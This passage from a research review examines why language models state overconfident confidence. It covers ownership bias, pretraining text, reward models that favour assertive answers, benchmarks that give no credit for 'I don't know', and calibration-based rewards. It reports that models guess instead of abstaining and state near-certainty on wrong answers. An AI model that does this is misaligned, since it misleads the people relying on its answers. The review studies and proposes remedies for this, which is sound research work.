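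The ECEs depend on the question format, because the models are asked about all four options and three are always wrong. A model that replied "64%" to every option would have an ECE of 0.39, like the average base model, and one that always replied "86%" would have an ECE of 0.61, like the average tuned one. People normally ask only about the answer a model has chosen. The base models chose the right option 68% of the time and the tuned models 73%. If they gave the same fixed replies about only those choices, the base models would be underconfident by about 4 points and the tuned ones overconfident by about 13. Real replies vary more, so this calculation only illustrates the effect of the format. A test restricted to the models' own choices might attribute much more of the error to post-training.

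Base models may also fail to follow the request and instead write a percentage that commonly appears in such a place, without relating it to the answer, much as the one base model that Ghosh and colleagues tested used only two labels. The P(True) results support this reading. When asked whether an option was correct, the same base models gave fairly well-calibrated probabilities to the word "True", so they had some information about which options were right that their written percentages did not convey.

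Subtracting 0.39 from 0.61 also doesn't give post-training's share of the error, because post-training may have replaced the base models' habits with worse ones instead of adding to the old error. The ECEs would look the same in either case. The answer-probability row is also hard to compare with the others, because its figures appear to cover only the chosen answer.

### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that part of a tuned model's overconfidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. They showed the models a question and one of its answer options in two formats. In one, the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, and the user then asked how confident the model was. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the option.

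Models gave the same answer higher confidence when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The table shows the average difference in percentage points and the accompanying increase in ECE.

| Measure | Six open models, extra confidence | Six open models, extra ECE | GPT-5.2, extra confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 0.098 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 0.179 | 11.2 |
| Stated phrase | 26.8 | 0.261 | 22.2 |

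The researchers call this ownership bias. It varies widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. The gap was widest for some wrong options, which got almost no confidence when they appeared in the user's message but up to 60% when they appeared in the assistant's turn.

Only one of the four options can be correct, so a consistent model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. They added up to 198–315%, depending on the method, when the options were in the assistant's turn, and to 135–243% when the options were in the user's message. The bias therefore adds to overconfidence that exists without it.

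Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret the bias as a kind of self-consistency. Text in the assistant's turn is normally text the model found likely, so an answer's appearance there may serve as evidence that it is right. They also argue that the result is evidence against sycophancy being the dominant influence, since a tendency to agree with the user would instead raise confidence in the user's answers.

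This explanation is plausible but untested. In the MMLU experiment, the researchers inserted the answers, most of which the model would not have chosen, so the effect comes from the answer's position in the conversation and not from the model having produced it. The percentage question also differed slightly, with "the answer" in the user's version and "your answer" in the assistant's version. Another possible cause of the bias is that the example conversations used in training rarely show an assistant doubting what it has just written. Either way, post-training teaches the roles of user and assistant, so it is the more likely source of the bias, but the researchers did not test the base models for it.

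The paper proposes a simple remedy, copying a model's answer into a new user message before asking for its confidence. The MMLU results are weak evidence for it, because three quarters of the answers were wrong and any change that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. Questions without listed options, including grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA, provide better evidence. On those, the remedy lowered mean ECE by 0.06 to 0.18, depending on the question set and the method.

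### Asking for confidence or reading it from the probabilities

An influential 2023 paper, *Just Ask for Calibration* by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, found that the stated confidence of models trained with human feedback is better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Cacioli adds that the stated numbers were still overconfident when the prompt simply asked for them.

In the six tuned models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, stated percentages were instead less well calibrated than answer probabilities, with an ECE of 0.61 compared with 0.22. This doesn't refute Tian and colleagues' result, because they asked about the model's own answers rather than every option.

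A model's stated confidence can easily be better calibrated than its answer probabilities without containing more information. Gemma 3 4B, for example, seems to give nearly all its MMLU answers a probability close to 1, though only 58.1% are right. If it stated 90% every time, its ECE would fall from 0.42 to 0.32, and if it stated 80%, to 0.22. Post-training pushes answer probabilities so close to 1 that almost any tendency to state lower numbers looks like an improvement.

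The ranking is different for discrimination. In Cacioli's test of Gemma 3 4B, the entropy of the model's first answer token separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.554 for the stated percentage. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence had low resolution. In both cases, the stated number was the poorer guide to which answers to check.

The comparison also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang showed that the probability of a fixed answer can change severalfold depending on the text before it, so no single result can settle which measure is better calibrated in tuned models generally.

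Newer closed models may be improving on this. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on judging whether statements were faithful to a source, and found that the newest generation's verdicts agreed better with their stated confidence. But a model's verdicts can agree with its stated confidence and still be wrong too often. Some of the prompts also told the model that it had been overconfident in past evaluations, which an ordinary user would not write.

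Tian and colleagues' finding therefore probably still holds when answer probabilities have clustered near 1 and the model is asked for its confidence in its own answer. It isn't a general rule, and it never implied that the stated confidences were well calibrated.

### How a model produces the number

A model's internal states often contain information about correctness that its stated confidence lacks. Cacioli trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Gemma 3 4B to predict whether its answer was right. Their AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token, and all of them did better than the stated percentage. The best results came from the middle layer, at the last token of the answer.

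Other studies suggest that the problem lies in turning this information into a number. According to Cacioli's summary, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that models compute a confidence while generating the answer, store it at positions next to the answer and retrieve it when prompted for it. Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the internal signals for calibration and stated confidence lie at right angles, so moving a model's state along one direction doesn't change the other. A model could therefore carry a fairly accurate signal and still write an unrelated number.

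Training can connect a model's stated confidence to how often its sampled answers are correct. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched the share of correct ones, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The planned version used only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on false answers. Almost all the targets were then high, and the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli included the other questions, it rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, while a control with shuffled targets stayed at chance. The model then stated almost only 5% or 95%, and was right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% at 95%. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points.

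This second version was an unplanned follow-up on one small model, so it needs replication. The first version's failure is still informative, because a model that sees only confident examples gets no chance to learn when to write a low number. Ordinary fine-tuning data may have a similar effect, since its example answers are meant to be right.

Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders to look for the parts of Qwen3-4B that produce certainty and uncertainty in their box stories. Transcoders approximate a layer's computation with many separate features that are easier to interpret than the layer's own units. The uncertainty features they identified were more active in open stories and pushed the next word towards "might" or "could". Suppressing the top 20 reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 certainty features changed nothing.

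They conclude that certainty is the default, supported by many shared features, and that a small set of dedicated features must override that default to produce uncertainty. Amplifying the dedicated features by a factor of 2.5 or more corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences. Amplifying them by a factor of three also turned 30 of 82 wrongly certain answers into "I don't know". But amplification brought only 1 of 241 wrong ratings below 5, because the model already assigned 5 a probability of 0.95 on average. This may explain why the numerical scale gave the worst result.

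Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced how the tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B produce their stated confidence. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured the pull towards a high rating as the average logit of six high numbers, such as 85 and 90, minus the average logit of six low ones, such as 10 and 25. They then replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the right one and measured how much this difference changed.

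Replacing a wrong answer with the right one should raise confidence, but in some cases confidence fell sharply. The researchers used these cases to estimate how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference. In both models, the main contributors were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across three question sets. Each model had more than half a million connections, but the top 3,000 were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Without them, the pull towards high numbers fell by 74–79%.

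In further controls, these components responded to whatever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. They also overlap little with the longer pathway that the models use to recall facts. Zhao and colleagues infer that a compact mechanism produces a high confidence score by default and is poorly connected to the computation that could show whether the answer is right.

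Weakening the mechanism reduced the overconfidence. On PopQA, subtracting half of the average "overconfident" activation from the ten most important components cut ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.063 in Llama. Replacing the activations with one fixed value for all questions lowered ECE further in Llama, to 0.018. A fixed value contains no information about any particular question, so much of the improvement probably came from lowering stated confidence on every question, which helps most where a model is usually wrong. On MMLU, the best reductions in ECE were 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama, compared with 78% and 97% on PopQA.

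Zhao and colleagues suspect that post-training strengthens an existing tendency towards high confidence, but they tested only tuned models. They propose repeating the analysis on base, SFT and RLHF checkpoints, which could show whether the mechanism exists before post-training.

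## What pretraining text teaches about expressing confidence

Base models state badly calibrated confidence percentages even when the probabilities they assign to their answers match their accuracy well. This can happen because pretraining teaches a model to predict percentages the same way it predicts any other text. If a document contains "I'm 90% sure", the model lowers its loss by predicting "90", regardless of whether the writer was right or how often the model would answer the same question correctly.

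Suppose people who state a percentage after an answer write 100% half of the time, 90% three times in ten and 50% two times in ten. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly states 87% on average. If it gets 60% of the answers right, it is overconfident by 27 points, yet lowering its numbers would raise its loss. An evaluator who always takes the model's most probable number gets 100% every time, which widens the gap to 40 points.

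Training on text by better-calibrated writers would only partly solve this problem. The model would learn which questions people are sure about, but it may know more or less than they do, and pretraining text doesn't show how often this particular model is right.

Models do more than copy the most common number, though. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that models store an evaluation of their answer just after giving it, and that this evaluation explains much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't. Plausibly, the evaluation determines where on a scale an answer falls, while training text supplies the scale. If the scale in the text runs high, a model could evaluate its answers sensibly and still state numbers that are too high.

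### Percentages and hedges in training text

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted the percentages in a million samples from the Pile, a public pretraining corpus. The counts peak at multiples of 5 and 10, with large spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. Many of these percentages come from phrases such as "100% organic", from web page code and from the statistical term "95% confidence interval", and don't express anyone's confidence.

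Even "100%" rarely means certainty. Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of it in question and answer posts, leaving out code. Writers negated it in 44 cases, and about half of those expressed doubt, such as "I'm not 100% sure". Only 3 of the 100 expressed complete certainty. So the spike at 100% can't by itself explain why models state such high confidence.

They also tested what GPT-3, a base model from 2020, had learned about these numbers. After each trivia question they inserted a phrase such as "I'm 90% sure it's" and let the model complete the answer. With that phrase, GPT-3 answered 57% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Across four question sets and seven percentages from 0% to 100%, the ECE between the inserted number and the model's accuracy was 0.30 to 0.50. A model whose accuracy was the same at every percentage would have an ECE of 0.31 if it got half the questions right and 0.50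 if it got them all right, so GPT-3's accuracy hardly followed the percentages.

The model did react to extreme percentages. Its accuracy usually peaked when the prompt contained a figure from 70% to 90% and fell at 100%, which would make sense if "100%" in the training text is often an exaggeration or part of a denial.

Words show a similar mismatch in the Pile's Stack Exchange pages. "I'm sure" and "It must be" occur 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" occur 222 times in questions and 436 in answers. People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people answering often hedge to be polite. A base model that learned its tone from these pages would hedge more when answering, so pretraining text doesn't always teach models to sound sure.

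The pattern varies by type of text. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, found that "100" is especially common among the percentages in newspaper articles, where quoted speakers claim absolute certainty, while "50" is more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Expressions such as "probably" that were common in these corpora also tended to be common in the replies of six commercial chatbots, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. For numbers, the correlations were only 0.06 to 0.47. They couldn't tell whether the chatbots' developers had used these corpora, and the chatbots had all been through post-training.

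Ulmer and colleagues sampled 10,000 examples from each of four post-training instruction datasets. In three of them, expressions that strengthen a claim outnumbered expressions that weaken it. The exception was the Tülu 3 data, which were used to train the model whose confident errors rose fourfold after SFT. In most of the datasets, however, the largest group of expressions was neutral or ambiguous.

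### Round numbers and human overconfidence

People treat multiples of 5 as round and use them as approximations, so someone who says "65% sure" rarely means to exclude 63%. Language models also favour multiples of 5 in some tasks. In *CBEval* (2024), a model did so when grading student essays, and the most common score across the experiments was 65 out of 100.

How often a number appears in pretraining text is a poor guide to when a model will use it. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 15 pairs of base and tuned models for a random integer and calculated the probability of each possible reply. The base models gave multiples of 10 between 0.92 and 1.12 times the probability that an even spread would give them, even though such numbers are common in text. The tuned models gave them at most 0.12 times that probability. Post-training made the models avoid round numbers, so a tuned model's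 habits with numbers need not come from its pretraining text.

If models learned confidence from people, they might make the same mistakes. Psychologists have found that people overestimate their results on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions at high school, college and expert level. The models showed the same tendency, but their confidence changed even less with difficulty than people's did.

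The size of the effect is easiest to see in Llama 3 70B, which got 90% of the high school biology questions right with an ECE of 0.02, so its average stated confidence was about 90%. On expert physics it got 35% right with an ECE of 0.47. If that error is all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 82%, only roughly 8 points lower than in biology, although its accuracy was 55 points lower. Imitating people can explain the direction of the error, but a model that imitated them closely would lower its confidence more.

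The form of the request also affected calibration. When Xu and colleagues asked the models to look at ten questions and estimate how many they could answer, without answering any, average ECE across nine sets of questions fell from 0.27 to 0.15 in Llama, from 0.33 to 0.14 in Claude and from 0.23 to 0.13 in GPT-4o. They suggest that answering a question interferes with judging it. Alternatively, the two requests may resemble different kinds of text, since people predicting a test score often expect some mistakes, while people who have just given an answer usually stand by it.

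The models also stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence as a layman, though their accuracy barely changed. Ulmer and colleagues gave chatbots different social roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss, and asked them the same 250 trivia questions. Calibration varied drastically between roles. Both results fit the idea that stated confidence is partly a prediction of what such a speaker would say. However, all these models had been through post-training, so the results can't show that pretraining alone produces the effect.

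### Tracing stated confidence to training examples

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) used a three-step method called TracVC to look for the training examples that influence the confidence a model states.

1. A model answers a question, then states a probability between 0 and 1 that its answer is correct.
2. A search engine retrieves ten training examples that share words with the question and answer ("content" examples), and ten that share words with the request for a probability and the number given ("confidence" examples). It does this separately for pretraining and post-training data.
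3. TracVC estimates how strongly each example influenced the model's output.

The estimate uses gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text shows which changes to a model's parameters would make that text more or less likely. If the gradients for a training example and for the model's exchange point in similar directions, a training step on the example would also have made the exchange more likely. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

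influence = cos(∇loss(example), ∇loss(question, answer, request, number))

Xia and colleagues then compared every content example with every confidence example for the same question. They divided the number of comparisons in which the content example scored higher by the number in which the confidence example did. A ratio above 1 means that texts about the subject had more influence than generic talk about confidence.

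They applied this to 11 post-training checkpoints of the open models OLMo 2 13B, OLMo 2 7B, the original OLMo 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The 4,817 questions came from five sets, including TriviaQA, PopQA and TruthfulQA. The table gives the ratios for the fully tuned OLMo models. The last column, calculated from the combined ratio, is the share of comparisons in which the content example had more influence.

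| Model | Pretraining examples | Post-training examples | Combined | Content example ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

For OLMo 2 13B, generic talk about confidence outweighed relevant content on all five question sets. Xia and colleagues infer that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified, and suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns. For both OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 7B, the most influential example was a pretraining text about confidence on more than half of the questions.

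The pattern is stronger in those top examples than in the rest of the data. OLMo 7B's combined ratio is above 1 even though confidence texts usually came first. In OLMo 2 13B, the ten content examples had a higher average influence than the ten confidence examples, the reverse of what the top examples suggest. Xia and colleagues warn that the most influential examples can mislead.

Later stages of post-training changed the ratio in opposite directions. DPO or RLVR raised it in OLMo 7B and Tülu 3 8B but not in the two OLMo 2 models. Since these stages generally didn't move the ratio across 1, Xia and colleagues suggest that pretraining determines whether it is above or below 1. But the earliest checkpoints they tested had already been through SFT, so SFT could have determined this instead.

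### How much the ratios explain

The method may not isolate the stated number, because the gradient covers the whole exchange and the number is only a few tokens of it. When Xia and colleagues left the number out, the combined ratios barely changed, going from 0.78 to 0.75, from 1.42 to 1.41 and from 1.16 to 1.17. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the ratio mostly reflects the question, the answer and the wording of the request.

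Because that wording was the same for every question, the confidence examples must have been nearly the same few texts each time, varying only with the number. A model's ratio could therefore depend heavily on ten or so documents. The search also matches words rather than meanings, so it can return texts that contain "probability" and "answer" but in which no one says how sure they are, and it misses relevant passages that use other words.

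Another problem with the OLMo 2 results is that Xia and colleagues searched an existing index of Dolma 1.7, the collection associated with the original OLMo. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens in OLMo 2's pretraining mix came from a different web collection, DCLM-Baseline. Both collections consist largely of crawled web pages and probably overlap, but some of the texts that TracVC identified as influential may not have been in OLMo 2's training data.

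The two OLMo 2 models also share this pretraining mix, yet their ratios fall on opposite sides of 1. The difference must therefore come from something other than the kind of text, such as the models' size, the rest of their training or noise in the estimates. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that individual scores of this kind are noisy and sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining a model.

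Even a perfect influence score would not explain why models' stated confidence is too high. Xia and colleagues did not report whether models with lower ratios were more overconfident, and it isn't obvious that they would be. A text about confidence could teach a model to use percentages carefully, while an article about the relevant subject could still leave it too sure of a wrong answer. The study is better evidence that generic text about confidence has some influence than that it causes overconfidence.

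### Text written by earlier models

Pretraining text is no longer all written by humans. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much pretraining text. After correcting for the detectors' errors, they estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

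The share of AI text in a pretraining corpus may differ, because developers filter pages for quality. It was also less common on the most widely linked sites (11.6%) than on the least linked (27.5%).

Developers also add model-written text deliberately. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3's midtraining included 10.7 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics and 1.9 billion of synthetic reasoning. OLMo 2's midtraining used instruction data from Dolma 1.7. TracVC searched the same collection, so it may have counted some instruction data as pretraining text.

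Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how one model's behaviour could pass to the next. Companies mix a model's successful answers into the training data of its successors, and other outputs reach that data through ordinary web text. If post-trained models express too much confidence, their successors could learn to do the same in pretraining. A base model's overconfidence would then be a delayed effect of an earlier model's post-training.

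Some indirect evidence suggests that model-written text in pretraining data could make base models sound more certain. Base models already behave like assistants in some ways. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, they refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Language models also hedge less than people in at least one setting. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people giving persuasive advice used hedging words about 40% more often than language models did. Persuasion is an unusual task, but more text of this kind would teach a base model to make claims without hedging more often.

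Other evidence suggests that the effect is limited. The base models Ansari tested, including recent ones such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3, showed none of the tuned models' aversion to round numbers, so even a strong habit of AI assistants doesn't necessarily reach base models through the web. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained before ChatGPT existed, already failed to connect percentages with accuracy. A direct test would train otherwise identical base models on web text from before and after 2022, then compare the confidence they state.

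## Rewards that favour guessing and sounding sure

Pretraining teaches a model many ways to express confidence, from flat assertion to heavy hedging. Post-training rewards some of these more than others, so it can change how sure a model sounds without teaching it new facts. The reward may come from human raters, a reward model that imitates them, or a program that checks the answer.

### Raters and reward models

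*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of stated confidence before and after preference training. Two pairs of models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. One model in each pair had been trained with SFT only, and the other had also had preference training, using DPO in one pair and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, in the other. The SFT-only models used much of the scale, while the preference-trained models mostly gave ratings near the top.

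Leng and colleagues suspected that the reward models were responsible. They tested this by adding a confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each response in RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which one is better than the other. When two copies of a response differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score. This is reasonable for the better response of a pair, which probably deserves more confidence, but the reward models did the same for the worse response. When the worse response had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, they picked the worse response much more often than they had without confidence scores.

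The researchers tried two repairs. In one, they fine-tuned the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on good responses and below it on bad ones. In the other, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores during PPO:

adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − average) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward model's score for the response without its confidence number, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores 1 point above the average, stating 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and stating 0.1 subtracts 0.8. If it scores 1 point below the average, the signs reverse. Both fixes gave a lower ECE than standard PPO, with similar or better accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, the first one lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

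However, the reward models' bias towards high confidence scores can't be the whole explanation. Standard PPO made stated confidence less well calibrated even though none of its training prompts asked for a confidence score. Any effect of the reward model on these scores must therefore have been indirect, perhaps because it gave higher rewards to assertive answers in general.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with strengthening phrases 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. If these scores are on the usual logistic scale, a gap of 5.89 between a plain answer and a hedged one means the model predicts that raters will choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. In the human preference data, raters marked down hedged answers but didn't favour strengthened ones.

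*Relying on the Unreliable* also reports that RLHF models used more strengthening phrases than hedges, whereas base models and models with only instruction tuning did the opposite. Plain statements score best, but hedges lower the score more than strengthening phrases do, which can explain this pattern in RLHF models. The base models' hedging also fits the Stack Exchange pages in the Pile, where people answering questions often hedge. If these models are typical, the more confident tone came mainly from preference training. In the Tülu 3 line, however, confident errors had already begun to increase during SFT.

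Reward models still had this bias in 2026. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an unbiased reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. This order allows some penalty for hedging, since a plain right answer is more useful than a hedged one. But when the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The researchers then found a direction in the models' internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones with the same content. Using this direction to correct the scores reduced the bias in every model they tested.

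In a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), raters were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text, which suggests one reason they might pass on such a bias. Ulmer and colleagues summarize psychological research showing that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility once listeners learn that they were wrong. A rater who compares two answers and moves on may never learn that a confident answer was wrong, which is another possible reason. These studies show that the bias exists, but none measures how much of a current chatbot's overconfidence it causes.

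### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

A program that checks answers can reward guessing even if it doesn't reward an assertive tone. Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers survive post-training because developers optimize models for tests that penalize abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test taker believes about the answer.

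Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 8 of the 40 right and scores 68, so it ranks higher even though it gave 32 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would be to answer only if more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 20% chance of being right now scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, and the model that guessed on 40 questions scores 68 − 96 = −28. Some school and university entrance exams already work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the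 American SAT. Stating the threshold matters because the right amount of caution depends on it. Without it, two equally knowledgeable models could rank differently just because they assumed different penalties.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may score "I don't know" below an answer rated fair that contains a false claim. They did not train models under different grading rules, so their claim that grading makes false answers persist rests on reasoning about incentives. They acknowledge that post-training reduces some kinds of false answer, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

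The argument explains a failure to abstain better than it explains high stated confidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, "15 June, but that's a wild guess" scores the same as "15 June", so the grading doesn't discourage hedging. Yet Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts, and ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Right-or-wrong grading could explain why it never declined, but raters and reward models seem a more likely cause of the lack of hedging.

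According to Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*, OpenAI says that GPT-5 produces significantly fewer falsehoods than its predecessors, but that the problem remains and the whole industry needs to change how it scores models.

Some newer benchmarks report errors separately. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, publishes a hallucination rate alongside accuracy. Live in the Future, a news site, reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model up to then on this test, at 57%. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining nearly nine times in ten. Humanity's Last Exam now reports calibration error too, though a model can still raise its accuracy by guessing.

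Stating the penalty in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough, since the models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* almost never abstained even when told of a penalty. Developers probably need to build the penalty into training for the proposal to change behaviour.

### Adding stated confidence to the reward

RLVR, which rewards answers that a checker marks correct, has the same scoring rule as the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed that rule and kept the rest of the training similar. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reward is

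reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score for that answer.

Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 0.95, the Brier term costs 0.05² = 0.0025 when the answer is right and 0.95² = 0.9025 when it is wrong, which comes to 0.36 on average. If it states 0.6, the average cost is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. In general, for a true chance p, the expected cost is

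p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and it is lowest at q = p. A model that states its true chance earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under the ordinary reward, by contrast, q doesn't appear at all, and every stated confidence earns the same.

The Brier term is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, proved that averaging the penalty test over many thresholds gives a reward under which the true chance of being right is always an optimal confidence to state. Suppose a grader runs the test at every threshold t from 0 to 1, counts the model as answering wherever its stated confidence c is above t, and gives each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t). The average scores are

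right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −c²

The RLCR reward takes these same two values, so training with RLCR amounts to training on the penalty test at every threshold at once.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Ordinary RL raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy with an ECE of 0.03. The RLCR model's stated confidence was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50 for ordinary RL.

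Ordinary RL therefore worsened ECE only on tasks it didn't train, where accuracy hardly improved. Two later studies repeated the comparison with other models. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 7 and 30 billion parameters at the company Cohere. The table shows results on tasks unlike the training data. Training used HotpotQA in the first row and mathematics in the others.

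| Study and model | ECE, start | ECE, ordinary RL | ECE, RLCR | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, ordinary RL | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, six tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, five tests | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 47.8% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, six tests | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 43.5% | 47.6% | 46.0% |
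| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, six tests | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B (DeepSeek-R1 distilled), six tests | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 46.0% | 40.5% | 42.1% |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B, GPQA | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 35.7% | 38.6% | 38.7% |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B, GPQA | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 42.8% |

In every row, ordinary RL raised ECE and RLCR lowered it to well below its starting value. If nearly all of this error is overconfidence, accuracy plus ECE gives the average stated confidence. That average was between about 78% and 93% before training, and at least 93% in every row after ordinary RL. In several rows it was close to 100% and the AUROC was about 0.50, so the model stated near-total certainty almost every time.

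This side effect is surprising because the ordinary reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, and Damani and colleagues asked their ordinary RL model to state its confidence only when they tested it. RL of this kind makes a model converge on one answer, and the loss of variety may carry over to the confidence it states afterwards, but none of these experiments tests that.

RLCR differs from ordinary RL in both its reward and its prompt, which tells the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues found that adding this analysis to the ordinary RL model reduced its ECE on other tasks only from 0.46 to 0.39, while removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.21 to 0.26. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

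RLCR doesn't make models reliable everywhere. An ECE of 0.2 or more on unfamiliar tasks is still large. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the 30-billion-parameter model that Finlay and colleagues trained with RLCR got about 5% right and had an ECE of 0.44. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was also 17 points lower than with ordinary RL.

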